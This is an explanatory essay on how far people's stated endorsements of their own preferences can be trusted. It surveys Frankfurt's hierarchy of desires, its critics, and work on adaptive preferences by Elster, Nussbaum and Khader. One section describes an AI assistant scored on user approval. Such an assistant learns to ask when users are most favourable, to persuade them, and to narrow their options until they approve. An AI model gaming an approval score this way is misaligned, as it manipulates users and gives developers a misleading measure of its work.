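# How far people's stated approval of their own preferences can be trusted: framing, adaptation and the influence of the asker

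## What a second-order endorsement is and how the answer can go wrong

People have preferences about their own preferences. Suppose Ruth scrolls through her phone every evening but says she wishes she wanted to read instead. Her choice of the phone over a book shows a first-order preference, meaning a preference between outcomes or actions. Philosophers and economists call her wish a second-order preference, or meta-preference, which is a preference about which first-order preferences to have or to act on. If someone asks Ruth whether she approves of wanting to scroll or wanting to read, and she says reading, her answer is an endorsement, a person's stated approval of one of their own preferences, values or changes of preference. Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to state such things, and the elicitor is whoever or whatever asks, whether a form, an interviewer or an AI system.

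A designer deciding what Ruth's phone shows at nine in the evening, or an AI assistant managing her time, has to act on preferences that conflict. One proposal is to ask Ruth which of them she endorses and follow her answer, so that nobody else has to decide how she should live. But this assumes she is reporting a view she had already settled on, and even in ordinary circumstances she may not be.

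### Where the idea comes from, and its appeal

The modern discussion starts with Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. In the passages that course notes from Pomona College collect, Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in being able to form desires about their own desires. One of his central figures is an addict who takes a drug and wants not to want it. Such a man can say, and mean it, that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. (Philosophers dispute whether approving of a desire really makes it one's own.)

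Frankfurt also distinguished second-order desires from second-order volitions, and Ruth's sentence could express either. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, while a second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire should move one to act. His example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. Ruth may similarly want to know what it is like to be gripped by a novel, with no intention of giving up her phone for one. If so, an assistant that hid her feed because of that wish would have misunderstood her, though she had said nothing false.

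*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) points to a further ambiguity. It defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it, and distinguishes this from preferring to have a certain desire. Ruth might be satisfied if she picked up the book every night, even if she had to force herself, or she might be satisfied only if she enjoyed it. Ji adds that second-order preferences are hard to observe in behaviour because people nearly always care about outcomes too. If Ruth installs an app that locks her phone at nine, she may value being a reader, or she may just want more sleep. This difficulty is a large part of why people resort to asking about second-order preferences.

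Economists gave each person one preference ordering and expected it to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices. In a passage from *Rational Fools* (1977), quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen doubts that a single ordering can do all this. His alternative lets a person rank whole rankings, so Ruth can place a book-first ranking above a phone-first one while she goes on acting on the phone-first one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a first-order preference is open to criticism when it fails to comply with a second-order one, although on the view that goes back to Hume, reason cannot fault a basic desire. A critic of how Ruth spends her evenings can therefore appeal to her own standard.

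Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, gives the clearest example of how a person could use second-order endorsement to settle a conflict between their own choices. Norah chooses an apple when asked a week ahead, but a chocolate bar when the moment comes. An economist who counts only choices that stay constant across circumstances cannot say which is better for her. One who counts only deliberated choices will probably favor the apple, but then the economist, not Norah, has decided that impulsive choices don't count. Ferreira would ask Norah whether she would now want herself to make each choice again. If she would want to repeat the choice of chocolate but not the choice of the apple, he counts the chocolate as better for her.

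He distinguishes this from asking what she thinks she would choose, and the two do come apart. When Daniel Benjamin and colleagues put both questions to people in a 2012 survey, about imagined choices such as a job with more sleep against a job with more pay, 28% of the choices people expected to make conflicted with the ones they wanted themselves to make. (Strictly, this measures what people want themselves to choose, which is close to an endorsement but is not stated approval of a preference.)

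Ferreira, however, treats the answer as only one piece of evidence. When a smoker keeps smoking but says that she would want herself to stop, her behaviour and her answer conflict. He would have the observer stay agnostic about which course is better for her, leaving smoking legal and offering free consultations with a doctor. For Ruth, the equivalent would be an optional lock on the phone, with the feed left in place. The proposal that her endorsement should settle the conflict relies more heavily on the answer than Ferreira does, and he already treats such self-reports as fallible because they are open to deception, framing and strategy.

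### Four ways the answer can mislead

Suppose Ruth tells an interviewer that she wishes she wanted to read. Four different situations could lead her to say this.

Ruth may like spending her evenings on videos and have no wish to be a reader, but say otherwise because the interviewer comes from the public library. This is a misreport, an answer that differs from an attitude the person actually holds. A common cause is social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer one expects others to approve of. That answer depends on the audience, so Ruth might hide a real wish to read from friends who think books are pretentious. People can also misreport strategically, for instance if a reading app gives a free month to anyone who claims to want to scroll less.

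Or she may never have thought about it. Asked whether she wishes she preferred reading to scrolling, she says yes. She would also have said yes if the interviewer had asked whether she was content to prefer scrolling to reading. Neither answer would be a lie. Each is a constructed answer, which a person puts together when asked, without a settled attitude behind it. The conflict between the two is a framing effect, a difference in answers that comes from wording or presentation when the matter asked about is the same.

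Ferreira borrows a notation from the economists Bernheim and Rangel, in which a choice situation is a pair (*A*, *d*). *A* is the set of options, and *d* is everything else about the setting that may affect the choice but that the observer regards as irrelevant, such as how someone presents the information. A framing effect is a change of answer when *d* changes and *A* does not. Asking for an endorsement was appealing partly because it might avoid such effects in everyday choices, but the endorsement question has a *d* of its own, since Ruth is asked it in particular words at a particular hour.

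A constructed answer can still be worth something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incomplete preferences that can resolve in only one way from those that could resolve in several. If Ruth would reach the same view however she thought it over, working it out on the spot is closer to discovery, and her answer deserves some weight. If a different opening question would have led her to a different view, an observer learns more about the question's effect than about Ruth. The encyclopedia also reports that people construct preferences in complex or unfamiliar matters, and that time pressure and the form of the response affect the result. This suggests that the second case is common, though the encyclopedia doesn't say how common it is for second-order questions.

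The third situation is an induced change, in which being asked, or the exchange around the question, changes the attitude itself. The interviewer spends half an hour on the books Ruth loved as a girl, and by the end she sincerely wishes she wanted to read. Her answer is accurate when she gives it and misleads only as evidence of what she wanted before. The change may or may not be for the better, since the interviewer may have reminded her of something she cares about or merely charmed her. A problem arises when someone cites the new attitude to justify the conversation that produced it.

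Ruth's answer can also depend on what she is able to do in the evenings. Suppose she looks after her father, cannot leave the house after six, and gave up her choir years ago. In time she stopped wanting to sing. Between a phone and a book, she would sincerely rather want the book, and she has thought so for years. Her answer then rests on an adaptive preference, meaning one that a person's limited options have shaped. Jon Elster's example is the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Accounts differ on what makes such preferences suspect.

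Ferreira asks that self-reports be honest, informed, reflected and robust to trivial changes of context. Ruth's answer in this last case could meet all four conditions. Ferreira can accept this because he is concerned with what is good for a person as she actually judges it. But the answer could mislead someone deciding whether to pay for a carer two evenings a week, if they took Ruth's approval of wanting to read as evidence that she has no use for one.

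### Why the remedies differ

If Ruth is misreporting, an unsigned form that the librarian will never see removes most of her motive to do so. Privacy doesn't help with adaptation, because Ruth believes what she told the interviewer and would write the same thing on the form. In that case her options need to change, and perhaps no improvement to the questionnaire could substitute for that.

The natural remedy for a constructed answer is to give the person time, arguments on both sides and permission to say "I don't know". But a long, thoughtful conversation is also where an induced change is most likely. To guard against induced change, an elicitor would keep the exchange short and neutral, and would record what Ruth thought before it began. That does little to help someone who had no view to record. Because these safeguards conflict, anyone designing an elicitation cannot use them all at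 once and has to form some idea of which fault is more likely.

### Why an AI elicitor raises the stakes

A biased interviewer spoils one study, but a single AI system may put the question to millions of people. If its phrasing favours one answer, the errors all go in the same direction, and a larger sample does not average them out.

It can also choose its words for each person. A printed questionnaire has one wording, which a critic can read and another researcher can reverse. Ruth's conversation happens once, and its wording may draw on what she said five minutes earlier, so her neighbour may in effect have answered a different question.

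The most serious worry is probably scoring. Suppose a developer rates an assistant by the share of users who endorse the changes it has made to their evenings, and trains it to raise that share. If 80 users in 100 approve when the assistant asks just after a good chapter, and 60 when it asks the next morning, training will favour asking after the chapter. The score then rises without improving anyone's evening, even if nobody intended to mislead users. All four faults can raise the score in this way. Users may approve because they are polite to the assistant, because they are undecided and easily led, or because it has persuaded them. If it also controls what appears on Ruth's screen, it can narrow her options until she comes to approve of what remains.

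### Telling the four apart

A single answer is not enough to tell which fault caused it. It would help to reword the question, ask it anonymously, ask it again later, and ask it after the person's options have changed. The table shows roughly how the answer should respond to each variation if only one fault is present.

| If the answer is | Reworded | Asked anonymously | Asked again later | Asked after options change |
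|---|---|---|---|---|
| a misreport | same, unless the new words make the other answer respectable | moves towards the attitude she holds | same, if the audience is the same | no particular change |
| a constructed answer | shifts | no particular change | may vary, unless she remembers what she said | may vary |
| the result of an induced change | same | same | persists or fades | no particular change |
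| the result of adaptation | same | same | same, while her options are the same | may shift, perhaps slowly |

Induced change and adaptation look alike in the first two columns, and both look like an attitude that Ruth has always held and has no reason to doubt. Detecting an induced change requires knowing what she thought before the conversation, or comparing her with similar people who never had one. The last column is the hardest to interpret. If a carer arrives, Ruth rejoins the choir and a year later she no longer cares about reading, an old adaptation may have worn off, but she may also have learned something about choirs or begun adapting to her new circumstances. If she still wishes that she wanted to read, the old constraint may have had a lasting effect, or there may never have been an adaptation.

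Asking the same person repeatedly also has a drawback, because each round may change her mind or remind her of what she said before. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning people different wordings. If 60 in 100 say yes to one wording and 45 in 100 say yes to the other, then, chance aside, at least 15 in 100 would answer differently depending on the wording. But each person has seen only one version, so researchers can't tell whether Ruth is one of those people.

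## Whether approving of a preference makes it one's own

Suppose Ruth's answer survives every check. She says she wishes she wanted to read, and her answer stays the same when the interviewer changes the wording, when she fills in an anonymous form, and when she is asked again a month later. A sceptic can still ask why her approval of reading should count for more than her desire to scroll, since both are things she wants. Frankfurt and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave an influential answer in papers of the 1970s and early 1980s. They argued that the desire a person wants to be moved by is her own in a way that its rivals are not. Much of the later debate is about how to repair or replace this answer.

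### The hierarchical view

Frankfurt uses "will" in a narrow sense. A person may have many desires at once, and her will is the one that actually moves her to act. When Ruth picks up the phone, the desire to scroll is her will, however much she would also like to read. If she forms a second-order volition that the desire to read should be her will instead, Frankfurt holds, she identifies with that desire, withdraws from the desire to scroll, and makes the desire to read more truly hers. (He thinks this is possible only if she already has some desire to read.)

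Frankfurt illustrates the view with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The first wants not to want his drug. The second may feel torn, but he doesn't care which of his desires wins. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, his word for a creature without second-order volitions, such as an animal or a very young child. The third is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt says this man takes the drug freely, although he could not have refrained, because he has made the desire his own. Since the craving is the same in all three, the difference must lie in what each man wants his will to be.

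Frankfurt requires little of this second-order attitude. In a footnote he allows that a person may form it capriciously, without serious thought about the stakes, and says that it expresses an evaluation only in the sense that any preference does. Ruth's wish to be moved by novels could therefore be a whim. That may not matter for a theory of what makes a creature a person, but anyone planning her evenings around her endorsement would presumably want her to have given it more thought.

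Dworkin does require more. His "full formula", as Christman quotes it in *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), begins, "A person is autonomous if he identifies with his desires, goals, and values". The process of identifying must also be free of influences that make it alien to him, a condition Dworkin calls procedural independence. This condition is meant to separate influences that improve a person's reflection, such as good teaching, from those that subvert it, such as hypnosis. The later dispute is mostly about how to draw that line.

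Christman also finds "identification" ambiguous. If it means acknowledging that a desire is there, Ruth identifies with scrolling as well as with reading. If it means approving of the desire, nobody acts autonomously on a desire she disapproves of, and a fully autonomous person would have to be perfect in her own eyes. Ruth's scrolling would then not really be hers, which is hard to believe when she has spent her evenings on it for ten years. Christman later proposed requiring only that a person not be alienated from the attitude, though Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, argues against that change.

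### Why a desire about a desire should have authority

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) accepts that people can be estranged from their own desires but denies that orders of desire explain it. He points out that a second-order volition is itself a desire, and that a person can be indifferent to which of her second-order desires prevails, just as the wanton addict is indifferent to which of his cravings does. So a desire does not acquire authority merely by being about another desire. Ruth's wish to want to read only adds another desire to the conflict between reading and scrolling.

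Sometimes the higher desire is the one a person should give up. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel imagined someone who longs for a Porsche, wishes he didn't, and concludes that he should get rid of the wish because it takes the fun out of the longing. Ruth might decide the same about her wish to be a reader if it mainly makes her feel guilty while she scrolls.

Frankfurt anticipated part of this difficulty. A person could keep asking whether she wants to have each new desire, but he thought she could stop without being arbitrary if her commitment was decisive. For example, someone wholly committed to being moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can insist that no further question arises. Watson replies that refusing to ask about further desires doesn't explain what makes the last one a person's own. And if commitment is what matters, Ruth can commit herself directly to reading, without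 forming any desire about her desires.

The demand for further approval produces a regress, which depends on three premises:

1. A desire is a person's own only if she endorses it.
2. Her endorsement can make the desire her own only if the endorsement is her own too.
3. The endorsement is her own only if she endorses it in turn, at a higher level.

Ruth then needs a third approval to support the second, a fourth to support the third, and never reaches one that can support the rest. According to Christman, Irving Thalberg gave the sharpest version of this argument, claiming that procedural independence starts such a regress because every act of identification needs another to support it. Thalberg's *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978) opens by asking what distinguishes desires that come from childhood conditioning, hypnosis or brainwashing from desires that don't threaten a person's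 autonomy.

A defender of the hierarchy could give up the second premise and let the highest endorsement stand without support. But then a hypnotist who planted that endorsement would make every desire beneath it autonomous. Those desires would count as autonomous although they rested on nothing autonomous, which Christman calls the *ab initio* problem. It seems better to give up the third premise and look for something other than a further endorsement that could make an endorsement a person's own. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes structural views, such as Frankfurt's, from procedural ones, such as Dworkin's and Christman's, as two responses to the regress. Roughly, an endorsement is a person's own on structural views because of how her attitudes now fit together, and on procedural views because of how she came to have them.

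### When the first-order desire is the rebel

Marilyn Friedman's 1986 objection concerns which level of a person should count as her true self. In Christman's version, a woman hates washing the dishes but makes herself do it out of regard for a role her upbringing taught her. On the hierarchical view, her principles represent her, and the hatred is an impulse she has disowned. Friedman argues that people approve and disapprove according to their principles, that oppressive upbringings work partly by instilling principles, and that some impulses escape this training. If so, other people may have shaped the woman's approval more than her dislike, and her dislike may be the better guide to what she is like.

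One example can't show how often this happens. Upbringing shapes first-order desires too. For example, a man may have been brought up to feel contempt for housework but have reasoned his way to the principle that he should do his share. So Friedman's case removes the presumption in favour of higher-order preferences without creating one in favour of first-order desires, and anyone judging between the two has to look at the particular person.

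Watson points out that a person may recoil from divorce because of how she was raised, even after she has ceased to see any reason to stay married. Such an aversion produces guilt and is expressed in evaluative language ("divorce is wicked"), so it can pass for a judgement about what is good. Similarly, when Ruth says she ought to be a reader, she may be giving her considered opinion or repeating what her school taught her, and her words would be the same in either case.

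Cases where the two levels agree are harder to judge. Thalberg and Friedman both discuss a woman whose upbringing has led her to regard a subservient domestic life as her calling. She wants that life, approves of wanting it, and has no rebellious impulse that conflicts with her approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a similar, well-known case, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves cities for his job, and treats her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. Philosophers disagree about whether she lacks autonomy, and if so, why.

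### A hierarchy that someone else installed

One reason for the disagreement is that everybody has an upbringing, and it is hard to say when one stops being ordinary. The philosopher Alfred Mele is associated with cases that avoid this complication, which involve psychological twins, two people who have the same attitudes but acquired them in drastically different ways.

Suppose Ruth has such a twin, called Ines. Ruth came to admire readers slowly, through books she enjoyed and people she liked. Until last night Ines loved videos and thought novels a waste of time. While she slept, a hypnotist gave her Ruth's whole set of attitudes: the taste for both books and videos, the wish to be moved by the first, the opinions about a good life that support that wish, and complete confidence in all of it. If an interviewer calls on both women in the morning, they give the same answers. The argument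 from the pair is short:

1. Ruth and Ines have the same present attitudes, so any test that examines only present attitudes gives the same result for both.
2. Ruth's wish to want to read is her own, and Ines's, this morning, is not.
3. Therefore no test that examines only present attitudes can show that a wish is a person's own.

Frankfurt can reject the second premise, and his 1971 paper suggests that he would. It says that if someone deliberately turns another person into a contented addict, both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. Frankfurt also thinks it coherent that someone else could be responsible for whether a person's will is free. By that reasoning, Ines's attitudes are her own as soon as she endorses them. This is perhaps defensible as a view about blame, since if Ines steals a novel, the hypnotist's part in it might not excuse her. But it is a much less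 attractive reason to let her approval decide how she spends her evenings, because that would in effect let the hypnotist decide.

The second premise is a judgement about an imaginary case, with no measurements behind it. Readers who share that judgement can still test each proposed repair by checking whether it distinguishes Ines from Ruth.

Frankfurt tried to repair his account in 1987 by spelling out what makes an endorsement decisive, or wholehearted. The person must make it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind. Ines believes this because the hypnotist made her believe it, and the definition doesn't require her to have actually inquired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Andrea Westlund's parallel point that the Deferential Wife seems to pass Frankfurt's test, since she shows so little ambivalence about her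 role. "Decisive" could be read more strictly, so that there must be objectively good reasons for the person to identify with the desire. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) rejects this reading because it separates autonomy from the decisions real people make. Frankfurt later spoke of an attitude of "satisfaction" instead of a higher-order desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* records, but Ines has that attitude too.

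Wholeheartedness has a more modest use in distinguishing settled approval from ambivalence. Frankfurt observed that people can be ambivalent and self-deceived about their second-order desires as easily as about any others, and that someone with an unresolved conflict at that level may have no second-order volition. If Ruth half wants to be a reader and half resents the idea, her "yes" to the interviewer doesn't express a settled preference.

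Friedman's repair is to give no level final authority. She holds that a person becomes autonomous through integration, as her motives, intermediate standards and highest principles come to fit one another, and impulses can correct principles as well as the reverse. This handles the case of the woman at the sink well, because her loathing now counts against her principles. Ruth also fails the test, but she can't tell from the misfit whether to give up the phone or the ambition. Ines is at least as well integrated as Ruth, since the hypnotist gave her the same attitudes at every level. Christman objects more generally that manipulation can produce a coherent set of desires. He adds that extending the requirement over a whole life doesn't help, because severe enough conditioning could make someone develop her whole life along the lines her brainwashers chose.

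Watson's alternative has no hierarchy of desires. He distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, which involves judging it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing nothing good in doing so. A person's values are the ends and principles she would say define a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. For Watson, people act freely when their actions come from those values. He thinks people normally begin by asking what is worth doing, and their answer leads them to want to be moved by one desire rather than another. On this view, an interviewer who wants to know what Ruth values should ask what she thinks an evening is good for, not what she desires.

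Watson's account does give the regress a place to stop. Ruth judges everything else from the standpoint of her values. She can repudiate some of them only by relying on others, and repudiating them all would leave her with no standpoint. (Watson concedes that it is something of a fiction to credit most people with a worked-out conception of the good.) But this also prevents Ines from discovering what happened to her, because the hypnotist replaced her whole standpoint and left her nothing with which to doubt the new one. If he had replaced only her opinion of novels, her remaining values might have clashed with it and given her a reason to doubt it. Watson's account, like Friedman's, is better at exposing a partial implant than a complete one, and perhaps most real conditioning is partial.

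### Christman's test of history

Christman concludes that the test must look at how a person came by a desire. In a simple version, which he finds in a 1980 paper by Robert Young, a person is autonomous if she still identifies with the desire after learning where it came from. The interviewer would tell Ines about the hypnotist and ask whether she still approves of wanting to read. Christman objects that strong enough conditioning can make a person keep approving of a desire even when she knows its source. The hypnotist would only have had to instruct Ines to go on approving after she learned about him.

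Christman's own test is therefore whether the person would have resisted the desire while it was forming. Mele (1993) quotes the test's three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance did not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

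This test does distinguish between the twins. If Ines as she was before the hypnosis could have watched the hypnotist work while thinking clearly, she would surely have objected, and hypnosis clearly inhibits reflection. If Ruth had watched her own admiration for readers grow, she would probably have let it continue.

Mele doubts that a good history is enough, because the conditions don't cover the person's present state. He notes that the case might be different for a sprinter who judged it best not to run but could not control her desire to start. Christman told him in correspondence that he also meant to require minimal rationality in the present, which Mele calls a step in a promising direction. In a published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman kept the historical approach but conceded that he had focused too narrowly on desires.

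Applying the test to a real person requires finding out how she came by the desire. Ruth may remember that her mother read to her but have forgotten that her mother was cold to her on days when she preferred to play outside. Both could be true, and an account that emphasized the first would probably get a warmer response than one that emphasized the second. Relatives and old letters can fill some gaps, but if Ruth never attended to the process at all, the test depends on what she would have done if she had, which no record shows. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* addresses a related worry, that theories of autonomy require more self-knowledge than most citizens achieve.

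Judging the history also takes more than finding the facts. Ruth will assess her mother's methods by her present values, some of which her mother gave her. If she uses all her values, she may approve of her upbringing only because it succeeded. If she sets aside every value her upbringing helped form, she may have none left to judge with, and by Watson's argument she would no longer have a standpoint. So however good the records are, any judge will have been shaped by her own history.

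Christman could fairly reply that his conditions don't require such a judge, only one whose capacity to reflect works properly. But an upbringing can leave a person's reasoning intact while supplying its premises. The Deferential Wife might review her childhood calmly, make no mistakes, and conclude that it prepared her well for a life of deference. Christman seems willing to accept some results of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who think that women under oppressive regimes could autonomously accept their conditions, and *Autonomy and Personal History* argues that for any process that might be said to undermine autonomy, someone could autonomously want her choices to come about that way.

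Theorists who cannot accept this can say that a preference for subservience is never autonomous, however it was formed. The encyclopedia calls such accounts strongly substantive, because they restrict what a person can autonomously prefer. They don't require the Deferential Wife to judge her own preferences impartially, but they have the theorist judge them for her, which asking people what they endorse was meant to avoid.

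Ruth can assess a particular influence if she has some values that it did not produce. The values Ines held before the hypnosis are ideal for judging it. If a persuasive friend had talked Ruth into admiring readers last spring, she could judge that influence nearly as well by the opinions she held in the winter. The method works best for recent influences of limited scope, and works badly for one that began in infancy and affected all her values, because she has no earlier values to judge it by.

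### Endorsement as evidence

None of these repairs makes a person's approval of a desire proof that the desire is her own. Ines passes the tests of present attitudes, and the test of history, when applied to a whole upbringing, relies on the judgment of someone whom that upbringing helped to shape. But the regress is a problem only if endorsement has to make a desire one's own. If endorsement merely gives an observer evidence of what matters to Ruth, it needs no further endorsement, just as a witness can be worth hearing when nobody can vouch for her. Ruth's approval is evidence because people's approvals are usually related to what they care about, and there is no particular reason to think she is an exception.

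How reliably approval indicates ownership depends on facts that these arguments don't establish. Ines's case shows that approving of a preference and owning it can be entirely separate, but not how many people resemble her even slightly. If Ruth approves of wanting to read but for ten years has put down every novel by page thirty, her behaviour is also evidence. An observer has to weigh it against her approval, and nothing in the hierarchy of her desires guarantees that her approval should count for more.

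## Adaptive preferences and the weight of a deprived person's approval

If approval is only evidence of what matters to a person, it should count least when her circumstances would have led her to approve anyway. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster uses the fable of the fox and the grapes to challenge utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On their view, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so because he was convinced he would never eat them, so his low opinion of them can hardly justify keeping them from him.

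Elster contrasts the fox with someone who plans her own character. She sees that something is out of reach and deliberately trains herself to want what she can have, as the Stoics advised. He thinks such planning is compatible with autonomy, whereas adaptation happens "behind the back" of the person (quoted in Colburn 2011, *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*). Adaptation also tends to overshoot. The fox only needed to stop wanting the grapes to avoid frustration, but he disparaged them as well.

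Ruth gave up her choir years ago. She may have found herself thinking that choirs are for show-offs, or she may have decided to stop dwelling on something she couldn't have. In both cases, if an interviewer asks whether she misses singing, she says no.

### Satisfaction as a measure of welfare

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that adaptation makes satisfaction an unreliable measure of welfare, especially for poor women. As Nussbaum reports Sen's argument in *Women and Human Development* (2000), people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction, which distorts a utilitarian's total of satisfactions. Sen's evidence includes a 1944 health survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta. Nussbaum adds that privileged people distort the total in the other direction, because they get used to being looked after and may be unusually discontented when it stops.

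One of Nussbaum's main cases is Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln. The kiln gave women heavier work than men, paid them less and denied them promotion. At home, Jayamma's husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. Nussbaum writes that Jayamma saw none of this as wrong and didn't waste time yearning for anything else. A government that judged its policies by people's satisfaction would see little reason to change her wages.

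But this describes what Jayamma accepted without protest, not whether she approved of accepting it. Her silence could have several explanations. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes people who have stopped wanting something from people who still want it but have learned that nothing they do will help, or that their wishes don't count. A labourer may also keep quiet only because she expects to be dismissed if she complains.

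Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in the desert near Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently didn't consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government, asking for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. This is better evidence of adaptation than Jayamma's silence, because the women's attitudes changed when they learned more about their situation. But the account of what they used to think seems to rest on hindsight, and the programme set out to change their minds. Asked about its biggest effect, they replied almost in chorus that they were cleaner now. A change induced by the programme could look much like the end of an adaptation. That doesn't discredit the change, since learning that you are malnourished is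 a good reason to become discontented.

### How the preference arose

Philosophers disagree about what makes an adaptive preference suspect, and they would judge the following case differently. Leela cooks for her husband, his parents and her sons, and eats what they leave. In lean months that is too little, and she is underweight. A health visitor asks whether she would rather eat with the others, and she says no. The visitor then asks whether she is glad to be someone who doesn't mind eating last. Leela says she is, because a good wife doesn't count mouthfuls. Eating last is her first-order preference, and she endorses it when she says she is glad not to mind.

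On Elster's account, the visitor has to find out how Leela stopped minding. If she ate with her brothers as a girl, wanted to go on eating early after she married, found it impossible and then decided that eating early was greedy, she resembles the fox. If she never wanted anything else, she is harder to place. Nussbaum reads Elster as counting only the loss of a desire that a person used to have. That would leave out lifelong habituation, which she thinks most of the interesting cases among women involve. (Her reading may be too narrow, since Elster speaks of adaptive preference formation as well as adaptive preference change.)

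Elster also offers a test that doesn't require knowing the person's history. If Leela wants to eat last and is free to do so or not, then necessity can't have shaped her want. This seems too generous, because a want formed under constraint can outlast the constraint. The test also can't show whether necessity shaped the wants of people who lack the alternative. If Leela's mother-in-law would never let her eat earlier, Leela fails the test, but so would a woman in her place who would have chosen to eat last even if she had been free to eat earlier.

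Colburn thinks Elster never explains why adaptation is worse than character planning. Colburn's own answer is that adaptation depends on covert influence, meaning an influence that could explain a person's preference only if it stayed hidden from her. He argues that causation can't be the difference, because both processes are causal. Nor can being unconscious, because people come to want food and sleep without consciously deciding to, and their autonomy doesn't suffer.

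He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People come out wanting ice cream and think they want it for its own merits. Once they learn about the frames, they may find other reasons to want it, or they may disown the craving. Either way, they no longer have a sincere preference that the frames alone explain.

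Suppose Leela believes that men need their food sooner because they work harder, and that she came to believe this only because she had no chance of eating sooner herself. If she saw that this was her only reason, she could not go on believing it. The influence is therefore covert, and by Colburn's standard she has not decided for herself. Suppose instead that she remembers crying about her meals in the first year of her marriage and training herself to stop. The influence is no longer hidden from her, so if she approves on reflection of the ideal she was aiming at, Colburn's objection to covert influence does not apply. She gets the same amount to eat in both cases. In a note, Colburn mentions David Zimmerman's worry about people who, when their options shrink drastically, set out to eliminate the desires that make them unhappy.

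Bruckner (2011) argues in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn fails to establish that anything is wrong with preferences formed through covert influence. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, also considers how a preference was formed, but looks for injustice instead of concealment. He proposes that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when they result from oppression or injustice. On this view, if the household treats Leela unjustly, her preference could be suspect even though she remembers every step of her training.

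### What the preference is for

Nussbaum doubts that the way an adaptive preference formed can tell us whether to discount it. Children who want to fly like birds eventually give up the wish, as she gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. Like the fox, they adjust to what they can get, and they are probably better off for it. On her view, Leela's case is different because Leela has given up something that people have a right to. This claim requires a theory of which goods people have a right to. Nussbaum offers a list of central capabilities, meaning things that people should be able to do and be, which includes being adequately nourished.

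She would also say that Leela has to learn both that her situation is bad and that she is a citizen with a right to a better one. A person can know one without the other. Vasanti, another woman in the book, always thought her husband's violence was bad, but took years to see it as a violation of her rights.

On Nussbaum's approach, governments owe people capabilities, such as being able to eat enough, and let them decide whether to use them. An official therefore wouldn't be entitled to make Leela eat, and she could fast for religious reasons as long as she was able to eat. But her approval of eating last wouldn't release the government from its duty to make enough food available to her.

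In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader considers both what a person prefers and how she came to prefer it. She calls a preference adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if she formed it under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if she would probably give it up under better ones. Leela meets the first two conditions because she is underweight and formed her preference in a household that was short of food. She meets the third if she would eat with the others, rather than still eating last, once the harvests improved, she earned her own money and nobody objected when she ate. The health visitor's diagnosis is therefore partly a prediction, made before those better conditions exist.

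### Whether she would stand by it

Donald Bruckner proposed in 2009, in a test that Breakey quotes, that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. She need not have acquired the preference autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it.

Breakey supports this focus on the present with an example. Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis throughout her childhood because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now free of them and loves the game. Forbidding her to play because of what her parents did would only harm her, so a bad history is not enough to discredit a preference.

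Leela passes Bruckner's test if she would still make her remark about good wives after thinking it over. He then counts her preference as rational, whether she knowingly trained herself not to mind or her belief about men's needs conceals from her that she had no choice. Colburn objects only in the second case, where the influence on her is covert. Nussbaum regards the preference as a bad basis for policy in both cases.

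A deprived person's approval of her preference may have the same source as the preference, which is a difficulty for Bruckner. Colburn makes a similar point about Marilyn Friedman's example of the woman who hates washing the dishes. In his version she wishes she had no such disobedient feelings, and he suggests that this wish could be an adaptation to a chauvinistic society with few options for an independent-minded woman. Elster says in one place that drives produce adaptation and meta-preferences produce character planning. By that definition the woman would be planning her character whenever she brought her feelings into line with her wish, however she came to have it.

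We can doubt Leela's ideal for the same reason. She may have learned to admire wives who don't count mouthfuls because she was never going to get more food. If so, she can reflect on her ideal as calmly as the Deferential Wife does and still find nothing wrong with it. Asking her to endorse her endorsement only restarts the regress.

Bruckner grants that not all reflection counts. People can reflectively endorse irrational things, such as intransitive preferences, where someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. He also thinks that requiring critical reflection with full information about the alternatives would demand too much, and he admits that the notion needs more work. Most of the problem in Leela's case is deciding what kind of reflection should count. If the visitor only tells her to think it over, she will probably talk about good wives again. If the visitor explains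 how much food she needs and introduces her to women who eat with their families, Leela will have better grounds for her answer, but the visitor may also have changed her mind.

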